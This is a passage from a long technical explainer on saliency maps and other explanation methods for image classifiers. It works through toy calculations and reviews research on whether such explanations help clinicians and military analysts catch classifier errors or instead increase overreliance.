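| Average | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Raising either feature by 1 in a single cell raises that feature's average, and so the score, by 0.25. Every derivative is therefore 0.25, and so are both weights. Each value in the Grad-CAM map is a quarter of the corresponding sum, which gives 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.35.

The hottest cell contains the truck, although the aid would have labeled the truck correctly on a road. An operator who checked only the hottest cell would find nothing wrong. But 68% of the heat is in the other three cells, so an operator who compared the totals might become suspicious.

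### Why the map averages to the score

The launcher aid is a small version of a common design. The network averages each of its final feature maps, multiplies the averages by weights wₖ and adds a constant b:

y = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ + b

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so it is equally true that

y = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ (Σₖ wₖAᵏᵢⱼ) + b

The expression in parentheses is the class activation map, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. The score is the average of this map plus a constant. For the truck on sand, the score is 1.1 − 0.75 = 0.35. In such a network, every derivative in the Grad-CAM formula is wₖ/Z, so Grad-CAM produces the class activation map divided by Z, with negative values set to zero. The equation for the score holds for the full map, but generally not for the displayed map if some values were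 negative.

Such a map is not independent evidence about the decision. A second radar or another operator could contradict the aid's label, but the map only spreads the aid's own score over the image. The location of the heat does add something that the score alone lacks. Whether it helps to find errors depends on what causes them, as four photographs show:

| Photograph labeled "launcher" | Sum in each background cell | Sum in vehicle's cell | Average | Heat off the vehicle | Label is |
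|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher on a road | 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 8% | Right |
| Truck carrying a long pipe on a road | 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 8% | Wrong |
| Launcher on sand | 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 44% | Right |
| Truck on sand | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 68% | Wrong |

A saliency map shows which parts of the input affected the score, but not whether the score is right. An operator who rejected every label with more than half of the saliency outside the vehicle would catch the wrong label on the truck on sand, but would miss the one on the truck with the pipe, because that truck's map is identical to a real launcher's. We can learn how often each kind of error occurs only by counting a real network's errors.

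### A test at hospitals in two countries

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, made such a count for chest X-rays. They trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network with the averaging design just described. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and has no such averaging step.

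They tested both networks at three sites: the NIH hospital, Stanford Hospital, and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each X-ray, a network decided whether each of up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, was present, for a total of 303,768 decisions per network. When a network reported a finding (a "flag"), it was wrong between 47% and 66% of the time, depending on the network and site, so a warning about individual errors would have been valuable.

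On 520 findings at Stanford, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the finding 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. Radiologists who marked the most representative point hit the finding 88.8% of the time. The convolutional network's rate varied widely by finding, from 96% for enlarged hearts at NIH to 5% for thickening of the lung's lining in Hanoi.

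To test whether maps reveal errors, the researchers calculated each map's "enrichment", which is the share of the heat that falls on the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest covers. If 90% of the heat is on a chest that fills 60% of the image, enrichment is 1.5. If the heat is spread evenly over the image, enrichment is 1.

They compared enrichment with the network's own margin, the distance between its output and the cutoff for reporting the finding. Each score in the following table is the probability that the measure is higher for a randomly chosen correct flag than for a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 is perfect.

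| Network | Site | Enrichment | Margin | Change from adding enrichment to a combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Convolutional | Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Convolutional | Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |
| Transformer | NIH | 0.524 | 0.660 | +0.000 |
| Transformer | Stanford | 0.536 | 0.656 | +0.005 |
| Transformer | Hanoi | 0.522 | 0.681 | +0.002 |

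Enrichment was almost useless for telling right flags from wrong ones, except with the convolutional network in Hanoi, and even there the margin did better. The convolutional network's maps concentrated on the chest whether the flag was right or wrong, with median enrichment between 1.55 and 1.67. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that this evidence lies in the chest just as it does when the finding is real.

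The last column shows the main test. The researchers built an error detector from the margin and from how closely the network's outputs for the X-ray and its mirror image agreed. They fitted it with and without enrichment on half of the NIH test patients, then applied it to the other half and to the new hospitals. The confidence intervals exclude a gain from enrichment of more than 0.011 for either network at any site.

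Adding enrichment made the convolutional network's error detector worse in Hanoi because the relation between enrichment and correctness had reversed. At NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong when the detector's other inputs were equal, so the detector treated high enrichment as evidence of an error. In Hanoi, high enrichment was instead associated with correct flags. Two other explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, showed a similar change between the hospitals, so the problem was not specific to Grad-CAM.

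The mix of findings probably explains much of the reversal. Suppose enrichment is always 1.9 for enlarged hearts and 1.4 for cloudy patches in the lungs, whether or not the flag is right. If flags for enlarged hearts are mostly false alarms at one hospital and mostly correct at another, high enrichment will go with errors at the first and with correct flags at the second, even though it can't show whether any particular enlarged-heart flag is right. The study's figures fit this explanation. When the researchers looked at one finding at a time, enrichment distinguished errors from correct flags at close to chance level at both hospitals.

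They also refitted the detector with labeled cases from each site. This did not reliably help with flags at any site, but it helped detect findings that the networks had missed. The score for missed findings rose by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and by 0.024 for the convolutional network in Hanoi. The convolutional network's missed findings tended to have more concentrated maps than its true negatives, probably because the evidence was present but fell just short of the cutoff.

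A hospital would need its own labeled cases to get this benefit, and Chapagai and colleagues think it should use those cases to adjust the cutoffs instead. With the NIH cutoffs, the convolutional network detected 42% of edema (fluid in the lungs) cases at NIH but less than 1% at Stanford.

The study may understate the usefulness of saliency maps for two reasons. NIH's labels came from written reports, so some flags counted as wrong in the NIH data may have been right. Enrichment is also a coarse measure, which could expose a network that responds to a label in the corner of the X-ray but cannot distinguish a real tumor from a harmless shadow in the same lung. A radiologist might look at the hot spot, see no tumor and reject the flag. Chapagai and colleagues did not test readers, so their result applies to automatic checks of the hot spot's location.

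### Earlier tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that describes the network should change completely. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without training. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, partly because the method multiplies the gradient by the image.

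In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned the digit's shape.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the randomization test depends on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, so its original failure doesn't prove that it is useless on every task. Passing the test also doesn't prove that a method's maps reveal errors, since both of Chapagai and colleagues' networks passed the weight test with Grad-CAM, but their maps failed to identify wrong flags.

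Other tests remove the parts of an image that the map marks as most important and measure how much the network's score falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, found that the results depend on how the test is done. Grad-CAM did best overall when the researchers deleted regions, but another method did better when they considered only the regions marked most important. The study also warns against confusing a map that looks medically plausible with one that describes the network correctly.

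Maps can also be used to find a shortcut before anyone relies on the network. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts to test this. In one case they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all the children below puberty and trained a network to estimate bone age. The maps highlighted the tag when an X-ray contained it. But someone who doesn't suspect the tag may examine only X-rays without it, and a map can't highlight something that isn't in the image. Another planted shortcut, a blurred background, was difficult to detect even for someone who knew about it.

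The maps also produced false alarms, highlighting the tag to some extent even for networks that ignored it. In a user study with 200 participants, those given saliency maps did not reliably reject a defective network, even when they knew which shortcuts to look for.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may reveal unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations from networks with and without the shortcut. This helps researchers choose a method in the laboratory, but an operator has no shortcut-free copy of the network to use for comparison.

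### Radar and infrared images

The formulas apply to radar and infrared images as well as to photographs. The link between map and score also holds for these images if the network has the averaging design. For a radar track, plain or integrated gradients would give one value for each input, such as speed or altitude. Grad-CAM needs feature maps, so it suits images better.

The launcher aid's problem with sand also has a real counterpart. Networks recognize about 99% of the vehicles in MSTAR, a standard set of radar images of ten military vehicles. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network on these images with the vehicles blacked out, and it still got 73.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing. The background therefore contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles, but this result doesn't show that a network trained on whole images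 uses it.

A second experiment, on a newer dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle, is better evidence of that. Shaya trained networks on simple scenes and tested them on cluttered ones. Networks trained on whole images classified 22.8% correctly, while those given only the vehicles classified 30.8% correctly. The networks trained on whole images had relied on the background, which helped in training but caused errors in the cluttered scenes.

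Saliency maps have helped researchers find this shortcut. Shaya recounts that Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to a network with 97.6% accuracy on MSTAR and found that it relied on the background for six of the ten vehicles. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) shows maps for three networks that also highlight the area around the vehicle. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) used Shapley values to divide the score among the vehicle, its radar shadow and the background. The background's share ranged from 27% to 50% across eight networks, and the network with the largest background share also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%.

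These results can help an engineer judge whether a network will work in a new region, but they are less encouraging for an operator judging a single label. If a network relies on the background for most vehicles and is still right about 98% of the time, an operator who rejects every label with a hot background will reject mostly correct ones. The same rule might work much better on new terrain. Neither Shaya nor Li and colleagues tested whether the heat on a particular image predicts an error. Researchers could test this with the newer set, because it has a box around each vehicle and a separate group of unfamiliar scenes.

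Integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline, a completely black pixel gets no heat, however much it influences the score. This matters more in radar images than in photographs, because a vehicle's radar shadow is dark but reveals its shape. In Heiligers and Huizing's experiment, the shadow alone was enough to identify 77% of the vehicles. Li and colleagues used faint noise as their baseline, partly because of these shadows.

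The evidence for infrared images is more indirect. *Right Answer, Wrong Heat* (2026) tested language models that can also process images. In their written justifications for many correct answers about infrared images, the models cited shapes or headlight reflections instead of temperature differences. Because these were written justifications and not saliency maps, the study doesn't show whether a map could reveal a wrong label in an infrared image.

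## What people do with saliency maps

A saliency map may contain a clue to an error, but the operator has to notice the clue and interpret it correctly. Studies of maps have measured whether people like them, whether people can predict the network's answer, and whether people accept right answers and override wrong ones. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. For example, an operator may predict that the launcher aid will label a truck on sand "launcher" because they have learned from the maps that the aid responds to sand. Another operator may make the same prediction because they mistake the truck for a launcher, and will then accept the wrong label.

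### Whether people like them

People generally want explanations. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation with 950 online workers, then asked how accurate a network without explanations would have to be for the workers to choose it over one with explanations. On average, it had to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as driving.

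With the earlier payoffs (one point gained or four lost), an operator who accepts every answer ends up five points worse off whenever a right answer becomes a wrong one. Giving up 10.9 percentage points of accuracy would lose that operator about 55 points per 100 tracks, so the maps would have to prevent a lot of errors to be worth using.

The workers also rated their own understanding of the explanations between "fair" and "good", and lowered the rating after learning their scores. Several wrote that they had expected to do better. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people performed best with the versions of an aid that they liked and trusted least. A developer who chooses the display that operators say they prefer could easily choose one that they perform worse with.

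### Predicting the network's answer

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones with the network's results: six correct detections, three missed animals and three false alarms. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples, but not for the photograph they had to judge.

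Participants with maps correctly predicted 60.7% of the network's answers, and those without maps predicted 55.1%. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one photograph in 14. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, so somebody who predicted "yes" every time would have scored 71%. Participants could not have known that proportion, but the comparison shows that the maps taught them little.

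Participants were worst at predicting the network's errors. Across both groups, they predicted 79% of its correct detections, 47% of its false alarms and 37% of its misses. They expected the network to be correct in 67% of cases, but it was correct in 43%. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that they did not design the experiment to compare these kinds of photograph, but the pattern matches the earlier finding by Yang and colleagues that people expect a classifier to give the true label.

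The maps did change what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, 84% of those named by people with maps were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 55% for people without maps. This may have both helped and hurt them. If the network misses horses in dim photographs, the cause is the brightness of the whole image, which a map of important regions won't show. A map of a missed animal is also often nearly blank, because the network found little evidence there, so people can't use it to see what was missing.

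Maps helped much more in an experiment that Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) reported in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 online workers and analyzed results from about 240 in each of three tasks. Each worker studied five images with the network's answers, predicted its answers for seven new test images, and repeated this twice with new examples. Some workers saw maps with the study images, but none saw them with the test images, so the scores measure what people had learned about the network.

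One network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't easily tell apart. The third, ResNet-50, often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the average share of answers that workers predicted correctly over the three rounds. The "unrelated map" highlighted eye-catching parts of the image without using the network.

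| Study images shown with | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Unrelated map | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Plain gradients | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Of the six methods that Colin and colleagues tested, Grad-CAM raised the score for huskies and wolves by about 20 points. Its maps drew attention to the background, and anyone can apply the rule "snow means wolf" to a new photograph. Plain gradients helped most with leaves but did not help significantly with huskies and wolves, so a method that works for one network may be a poor choice for another. None of the six methods helped with the foxes.

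Colin and colleagues suspected that the fox maps failed because a map shows which parts of an image influenced the network but not what about those parts mattered. If the ears are highlighted on both species, a person still doesn't know whether the network responds to their length, their width or the fur inside them. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted parts of the two classes looked. The more similar the parts were, the less the maps helped. A map's score on the deletion tests mentioned earlier did not predict whether people would find it useful.

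Grad-CAM could therefore help operators learn that the launcher aid responds to sand, since they can see and name sand. It would probably be less useful for an aid that confuses two models of truck. But the evidence for this limit comes from a single pair of foxes, and the comparison of highlighted parts is a correlation across only three tasks.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Kim and colleagues tested separately whether workers could predict the network's answer and whether they could tell if it was right. They used photographs of birds and of everyday objects, and removed the class names so workers had to use the explanations.

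In one task, workers saw a single answer with its explanation and said whether they believed it. In another, they saw four possible answers, each with its own map, and picked the one they thought was true. They also picked the one they thought the network had chosen. These are the results for Grad-CAM, with 50 workers in each study:

| What workers did | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | Objects, network right | Objects, network wrong |
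|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the network's answer | 72% | 67% | 71% | 55% |
| Picked the true class out of four | 71% | 26% | 51% | 30% |
| Picked the network's choice out of four | 69% | 54% | 48% | 36% |

When the network had misidentified a bird, workers used the maps to correctly identify the species it had chosen 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They identified the true species only 26% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

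Workers believed wrong answers about birds nearly as often as right ones. If an operator with the same habits used an aid that is right on 80 of 100 objects, the operator would accept 58 of the right answers and 13 of the wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 81% would be right, compared with 80% if the operator accepted everything. The operator would score about 4, compared with 0 for accepting everything and 80 for spotting every error.

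Kim and colleagues could not include a group without maps, because workers who saw neither maps nor class names would have had nothing to judge. The experiment therefore can't show whether the maps themselves made people more credulous. Other research suggests that highlighting can do this. According to Alqaraawi and colleagues, Lai and Tan found that highlighting words in a review increased people's trust in a program that detects fake reviews, even when the experimenters chose the words at random.

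### Clinicians with right and wrong advice

The workers in these experiments had no special knowledge of birds or foxes and nothing serious at stake. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a larger, randomized test of reliance that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the records and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

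Each clinician first diagnosed two patients alone and then six with a model's advice. The model was reasonably accurate for three of those six and deliberately biased for the other three, for example by rating pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. The biased models' heat maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as bones with the low density common in old age.

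| Advice | Change in accuracy without maps | Change in accuracy with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73%. Maps reduced the harm from the biased models by about two points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The reduction could easily be chance, though maps might also undo a good part of the damage. These maps should have been unusually revealing, since every one came from a model with a known and irrelevant shortcut. If clinicians gain so little from them, maps of ordinary errors, which often highlight a sensible place, are unlikely to help more.

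An accurate map can also mislead. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a comparison of written and visual explanations for clinical decisions, found that correct explanations led people to agree with wrong advice. When the advice was right but its explanation contained many inaccuracies, people did worse. A physician who sees a box around a real shadow on the lung may take the box as confirmation that the shadow is a tumor, although it would be just as accurate if the shadow were harmless.

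An online experiment run in 2022 and published in 2024 tested two ways of explaining AI advice to 220 US physicians. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system that was right on six and wrong on two. Some saw a box around the region behind the advice, and the others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. Radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation by hand, so the boxes were probably better than a real network's saliency maps.

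| | Highlighted region | Typical X-ray for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes led physicians to follow the advice sooner, whether it was right or wrong. This helped when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the difference in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance, partly because each physician saw only two such cases. Because the advice was right in six of the eight cases, physicians still made more correct diagnoses overall with the boxes, about 75% compared with 71% without them. An explanation that speeds up agreement would help less if the aid were wrong more often or its errors did more harm.

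Both figures for wrong advice measure overreliance only approximately, because some cases were difficult and no group read the X-rays unaided to show how often physicians would have erred anyway. The physicians seemed unaware of any effect from the type of explanation. With either type, they rated the advice about equally useful and were about equally confident in their diagnoses.

### The cost of checking

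Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, propose a reason for such results. An explanation improves a decision only if it lets the person check the answer, and most explanations instead describe how the network arrived at it. In their best example, an aid answers that a maze has a way out and draws the route. A person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Without the line, the person would have to solve the maze or trust the aid.

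Even this check can only confirm an answer, not refute it. If the route crosses a wall, the aid has made a mistake, but the maze may still have another way out. An explanation also has to suit the question. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect the route to one exit to help little, because the person would need to compare all three routes.

A saliency map seldom allows such a check, as the examples of the truck with the pipe and the launcher on sand showed. A map with an obvious flaw gives the operator reason to doubt the classification, but the operator must then identify the vehicle from scratch and so saves no time.

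Fok and Weld reviewed 29 earlier tests to see whether people with an aid did better than either the people or the aid alone. They judged that the explanation let people check the aid's answer in five tests, and in all five the combination did better. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three, so did people who saw only the aid's answers and confidence scores. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were known. Beating both the person and the aid is also a strict standard, and an explanation could prevent some overreliance without meeting it.

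Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea directly by changing the effort of checking. In their account, people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the risk of just accepting the answer. A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose an aid is right with probability p, a right final answer gains G and a wrong one loses L. Doing the task alone costs s in effort and always gives the right answer. Checking the explanation costs v and always reveals an error, after which the person has to do the task. Compared with getting the right answer for free, the average costs are:

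- accepting: (1 − p)(G + L)
- doing the task: s
- checking the explanation: v + (1 − p)s

With p at 0.8, the cheapest choice depends on the other numbers:

| Situation | s | v | G + L | Accept | Do the task | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, explanation hard to check | 3 | 2.5 | 5 | **1** | 3 | 3.1 |
| Hard task, explanation easy to check | 3 | 0.3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | **0.9** |
| Easy task, explanation hardly easier | 0.6 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | **0.6** | 0.62 |
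| Hard task, hard to check, higher stakes | 3 | 2.5 | 20 | 4 | **3** | 3.1 |

In the first row, accepting everything is the sensible choice, even though it lets through an error in one of every five cases. An explanation matters only in the second row, where checking takes much less effort than doing the task.

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people and a simulated aid for solving mazes. With easy mazes, people followed wrong advice equally often with and without an explanation. With harder mazes, explanations reduced this overreliance, and they helped more when they were easier to read. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned more money. In the last experiment, people valued explanations more when they were easy to understand or when the mazes were difficult.

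These results are better evidence than the compilation of earlier tests because the researchers chose the difficulty in advance. They also suggest that overreliance is not simply a fixed human weakness. But anyone can check a maze's answer by looking at it, which is true of few classification tasks.

Developers who improve the aid in the second row from 80% to 95% accuracy give people good reason to stop checking, because the expected loss is then 0.25 for accepting and 0.45 for checking. People who stop checking will miss the remaining errors even if the explanation is excellent. Their reliance is calibrated if the stakes are as assumed, but an operator who underestimates the stakes will stop checking too soon.

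Written explanations may be easier to check than saliency maps in some tasks. A 2026 trial, *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, gave radiologists and other physicians a language model's advice in several formats. Step-by-step reasoning improved diagnostic accuracy by 12.2% over no advice and by 7.2% over an answer without explanation. It also led to more appropriate reliance on the advice, while a list of possible diagnoses made people more likely to follow wrong suggestions. The step-by-step format may have helped because each step names a finding that a radiologist can look for in the scan. The trial did not include saliency maps, so it doesn't show how they compare with written explanations.

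### Radar images and short deadlines

The effort of checking a highlighted region depends on how well the operator can see what is in it. In a clear photograph, an operator can recognize a highlighted pipe or patch of sand almost at once. In a radar image, a vehicle appears as a group of bright points that changes with the viewing angle. Highlighting those points shows the operator where to look, but the operator still has to recognize the vehicle from them, which is the original task, so v is close to s in the calculation.

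Setter, Marciano and colleagues studied 12 expert radar-image analysts from the Israeli Air Force in *The effects of the reliability of an automatic target recognition system*. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects from the MSTAR vehicle set, a mix of targets and distractors. A simulated aid drew red rectangles around the objects it classified as targets. The researchers told the analysts what share of the rectangles was correct, and compared their results with those on mirror images without rectangles.

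| Rectangles that were correct | Targets marked, without and with the aid | Distractors marked, without and with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% and 71% | 18% and 27% |
| 50% | 69% and 69% | 24% and 23% |
| 33% | 66% and 52% | 26% and 21% |

The analysts were more willing to mark any object when the aid's rectangles were reliable, and less willing when they were unreliable. Their ability to tell targets from distractors, measured by d′, did not change significantly with the aid's reliability. With the least reliable aid, they found fewer targets than without help. A rectangle is simpler than a saliency map, and 12 people are too few to detect a small improvement. Still, if pointing to the right place were enough to let experts check a radar image, the 80% reliable aid should have improved their judgment more clearly.

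Radar tracks are different again, because the classifier's inputs are a few named measurements. Suppose a learned classifier labels an object "missile" and the explanation highlights the missing transponder reply. This doesn't confirm the label, but the crew can follow it up, for example by interrogating again in another mode or calling the unit that controls the airspace. If the explanation highlights speed, the crew can read the speed but may be unable to tell whether the object is a fast jet or a missile. How useful the explanation is depends on whether the crew has the equipment and time to follow it up.

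Vasconcelos and colleagues count time among the drawbacks of checking an aid's advice. An operator can't use a check that takes longer than the time available, however reliable it is. The physicians in the X-ray experiment had no deadline and spent about 19 seconds on advice with a highlighted region. One account gives the crew that shot down the Tornado a minute, which would be long enough for that, but another gives it ten seconds or less. The comparison is rough because reading X-rays and reading tracks are different work.

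A deadline could also make a good explanation more valuable, because people don't have time to do the whole task themselves. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe a trivia game in which Feng and Boyd-Graber highlighted the words that a question and the aid's answer had in common, which helped players decide faster whether to trust the answer. Similarly, in the route experiment by Woroch and colleagues, the card that listed when the tool was reliable helped only under high workload. People could use both the highlights and the card at a glance.

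Slowing people down can make them rely on an aid too little. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment that forced people to think before they relied on an aid, for example by making them wait for its explanation. This reduced overreliance, but people also accepted less of the right advice, so they did no better overall. An air defense crew would not have time to wait anyway.

### Experts and training

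Supporters of saliency maps can fairly object that most of these experiments used untrained people. Fok and Weld point out that checking an explanation requires knowledge of the task. A radiologist, unlike a layperson, knows where a collapsed lung should appear. Kim and colleagues likewise say that an ideal test of saliency maps for bird images would use bird experts.

Evidence from experts gives this objection only limited support. Jabbour's clinicians treated such patients in their daily work, and the maps still did not clearly protect them from the biased models. The reason Jabbour gives is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is supposed to communicate. A clinician who knows what pneumonia looks like may still not recognize that a network has used bone density as a substitute for age. In a study of primary care physicians by Bussone and colleagues, cited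 by Alqaraawi and colleagues, a more detailed explanation led to more overreliance.

The experiment with 220 physicians included 132 radiologists, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. The radiologists' usefulness ratings differed more between right and wrong advice than the other physicians' did, which suggests they were better at telling the two apart. When the advice was right, radiologists benefited more from boxes than from comparison X-rays only if the system reported low confidence, and the other physicians only if it reported high confidence. So expertise changes how people use a highlighted region, though three-quarters of the participants were still residents. The experiment found no sign that boxes helped physicians reject wrong advice.

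Training people to read saliency maps can help only if the maps of right and wrong answers differ in a way people can learn. In the tests by Chapagai and colleagues, the network's confidence alone flagged errors almost as well as it did when combined with a measure of how concentrated the heat was on the chest. A trained radiologist might see more in the highlighted region than a computer's measure of its location captures. A direct test would have to compare radiologists with and without such training on the same wrong answers.

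Colin and colleagues' results offer a better case for using maps during training. After studying five photographs with Grad-CAM maps, workers predicted 78% of the husky network's answers on new photographs shown without maps, compared with 56% for workers who never had maps. An instructor could similarly use a few maps to teach operators that the launcher aid responds to sand. The operators would then check "launcher" labels on sand by looking at the photograph, without a map on the screen. However, Colin and colleagues tested only whether people could predict the network's answers, so someone would still have to measure whether operators taught this way override more wrong labels.

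## Similar cases and local rules as explanations

An aid can show the operator similar cases, such as three training photographs that resemble the new one, whereas a saliency map highlights parts of the image the operator is already looking at. If the aid labels a truck "launcher" and the three photographs show vehicles with long tubes, the operator can see that the truck has no tube. An aid can also state a rule for how the network classifies similar cases.

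### Neighbors, prototypes and counterfactuals

To find similar cases, a program needs a measure of similarity, and it usually takes one from the network. It runs every training photograph through the network and stores the strength of each feature in one of the last layers. For ResNet-50 this can be a list of 2,048 numbers per photograph. The program makes the same list for the new photograph and calculates how far apart the lists are, for instance with the ordinary straight-line distance

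d(x, z) = √Σₖ (fₖ(x) − fₖ(z))²

where fₖ(x) is the strength of feature k in photograph x. The training photographs with the smallest distances are the nearest neighbors.

A prototype is a case typical of a whole class, whether or not it is close to the new case. Some bird-identification displays draw a box around part of the bird, such as its head, and match it to a prototype. Participants in *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) preferred these explanations to the others they saw, although one objected that "very few bird species are differentiated based on their feet."

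A counterfactual is the closest case that gets a different label. It can be a real case or one that a program constructs by editing the input until the label changes.

The launcher aid, which labels a vehicle "launcher" if texture (T) plus tube (S) is more than 0.75, can show what neighbors reveal. Suppose its training data consist of two trucks on roads (T of 0.1 and 0.2, S of 0.2) and two launchers on sand (T of 0.8 and 0.9, S of 0.8). It labels all three of these new photographs "launcher":

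| New photograph | T | S | Distances to the trucks | Distances to the launchers | Three nearest neighbors | Label is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck on gravel | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 and 0.50 | 0.63 and 0.67 | Truck, truck, launcher | Wrong |
| Launcher on a road | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.60 and 0.61 | 0.70 and 0.80 | Truck, truck, launcher | Right |
| Truck on sand | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.70 and 0.80 | 0.60 and 0.61 | Launcher, launcher, truck | Wrong |

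Two of the three neighbors of the truck on gravel are trucks, which doesn't match the aid's label. This can happen because the aid adds T and S, while the distance compares them separately. The operator can infer that the photograph resembles the training trucks more than the training launchers, at least in the network's features, and that the label deserves a check. The neighbors aren't enough to conclude that the vehicle is a truck, because the launcher on a road has the same neighbors and is labeled correctly.

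Most neighbors of the truck on sand have the label it was wrongly given, so the operator has to compare the pictures themselves and notice that the launchers have tubes and the truck doesn't.

Operators can also use the distances to recognize unfamiliar inputs. A new truck on a road with a T of 0.15 would be only 0.05 from each training truck, but the three photographs in the table are all at least 0.4 from anything in the training data. That includes the truck on sand, whose neighbors look reassuring. Without the distances, operators couldn't tell that these photographs are unfamiliar, because every photograph has three nearest neighbors, however far away they are. An unfamiliar input can still get the right label, as the launcher on a road does.

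A counterfactual for the truck on gravel would be the same photograph with T just below 0.55, which the aid would label "truck". From this the operator can learn that a small change in texture flips the answer, but not which answer is right.

Neighbors also don't explain how an ordinary network arrived at its label, since the network doesn't look up old cases when it classifies a new one. They are the basis of the decision in classifiers that give each new case the most common label among its neighbors.

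### A rule that fits one case

Anchors is a method for describing a network's behavior near one case with a short rule. It looks for a few conditions that the case meets and that almost guarantee the network's answer. To test a candidate rule, the program makes many altered copies of the case that still meet the conditions and runs the network on them. The rule's precision is the share of copies that get the same answer as the original, and its coverage is the share of all cases that meet the conditions:

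precision = P(h(z) = h(x) | z meets the conditions)

coverage = P(z meets the conditions)

Here x is the original case, z is another case, and h is the classifier.

Suppose a network labels a track "missile" and the method returns the rule "faster than 400 meters per second and no transponder reply", with a precision of 96% and a coverage of 3%. Among 10,000 tracks, 300 meet the conditions. If the altered copies resemble real tracks, the network labels about 288 of those 300 "missile". But if only 60 of the 288 are missiles, the label is right 21% of the time. Precision measures agreement with the network, so an operator who read "96%" as the chance of a missile would greatly overestimate it. The rule describes part of the decision boundary, not the error boundary.

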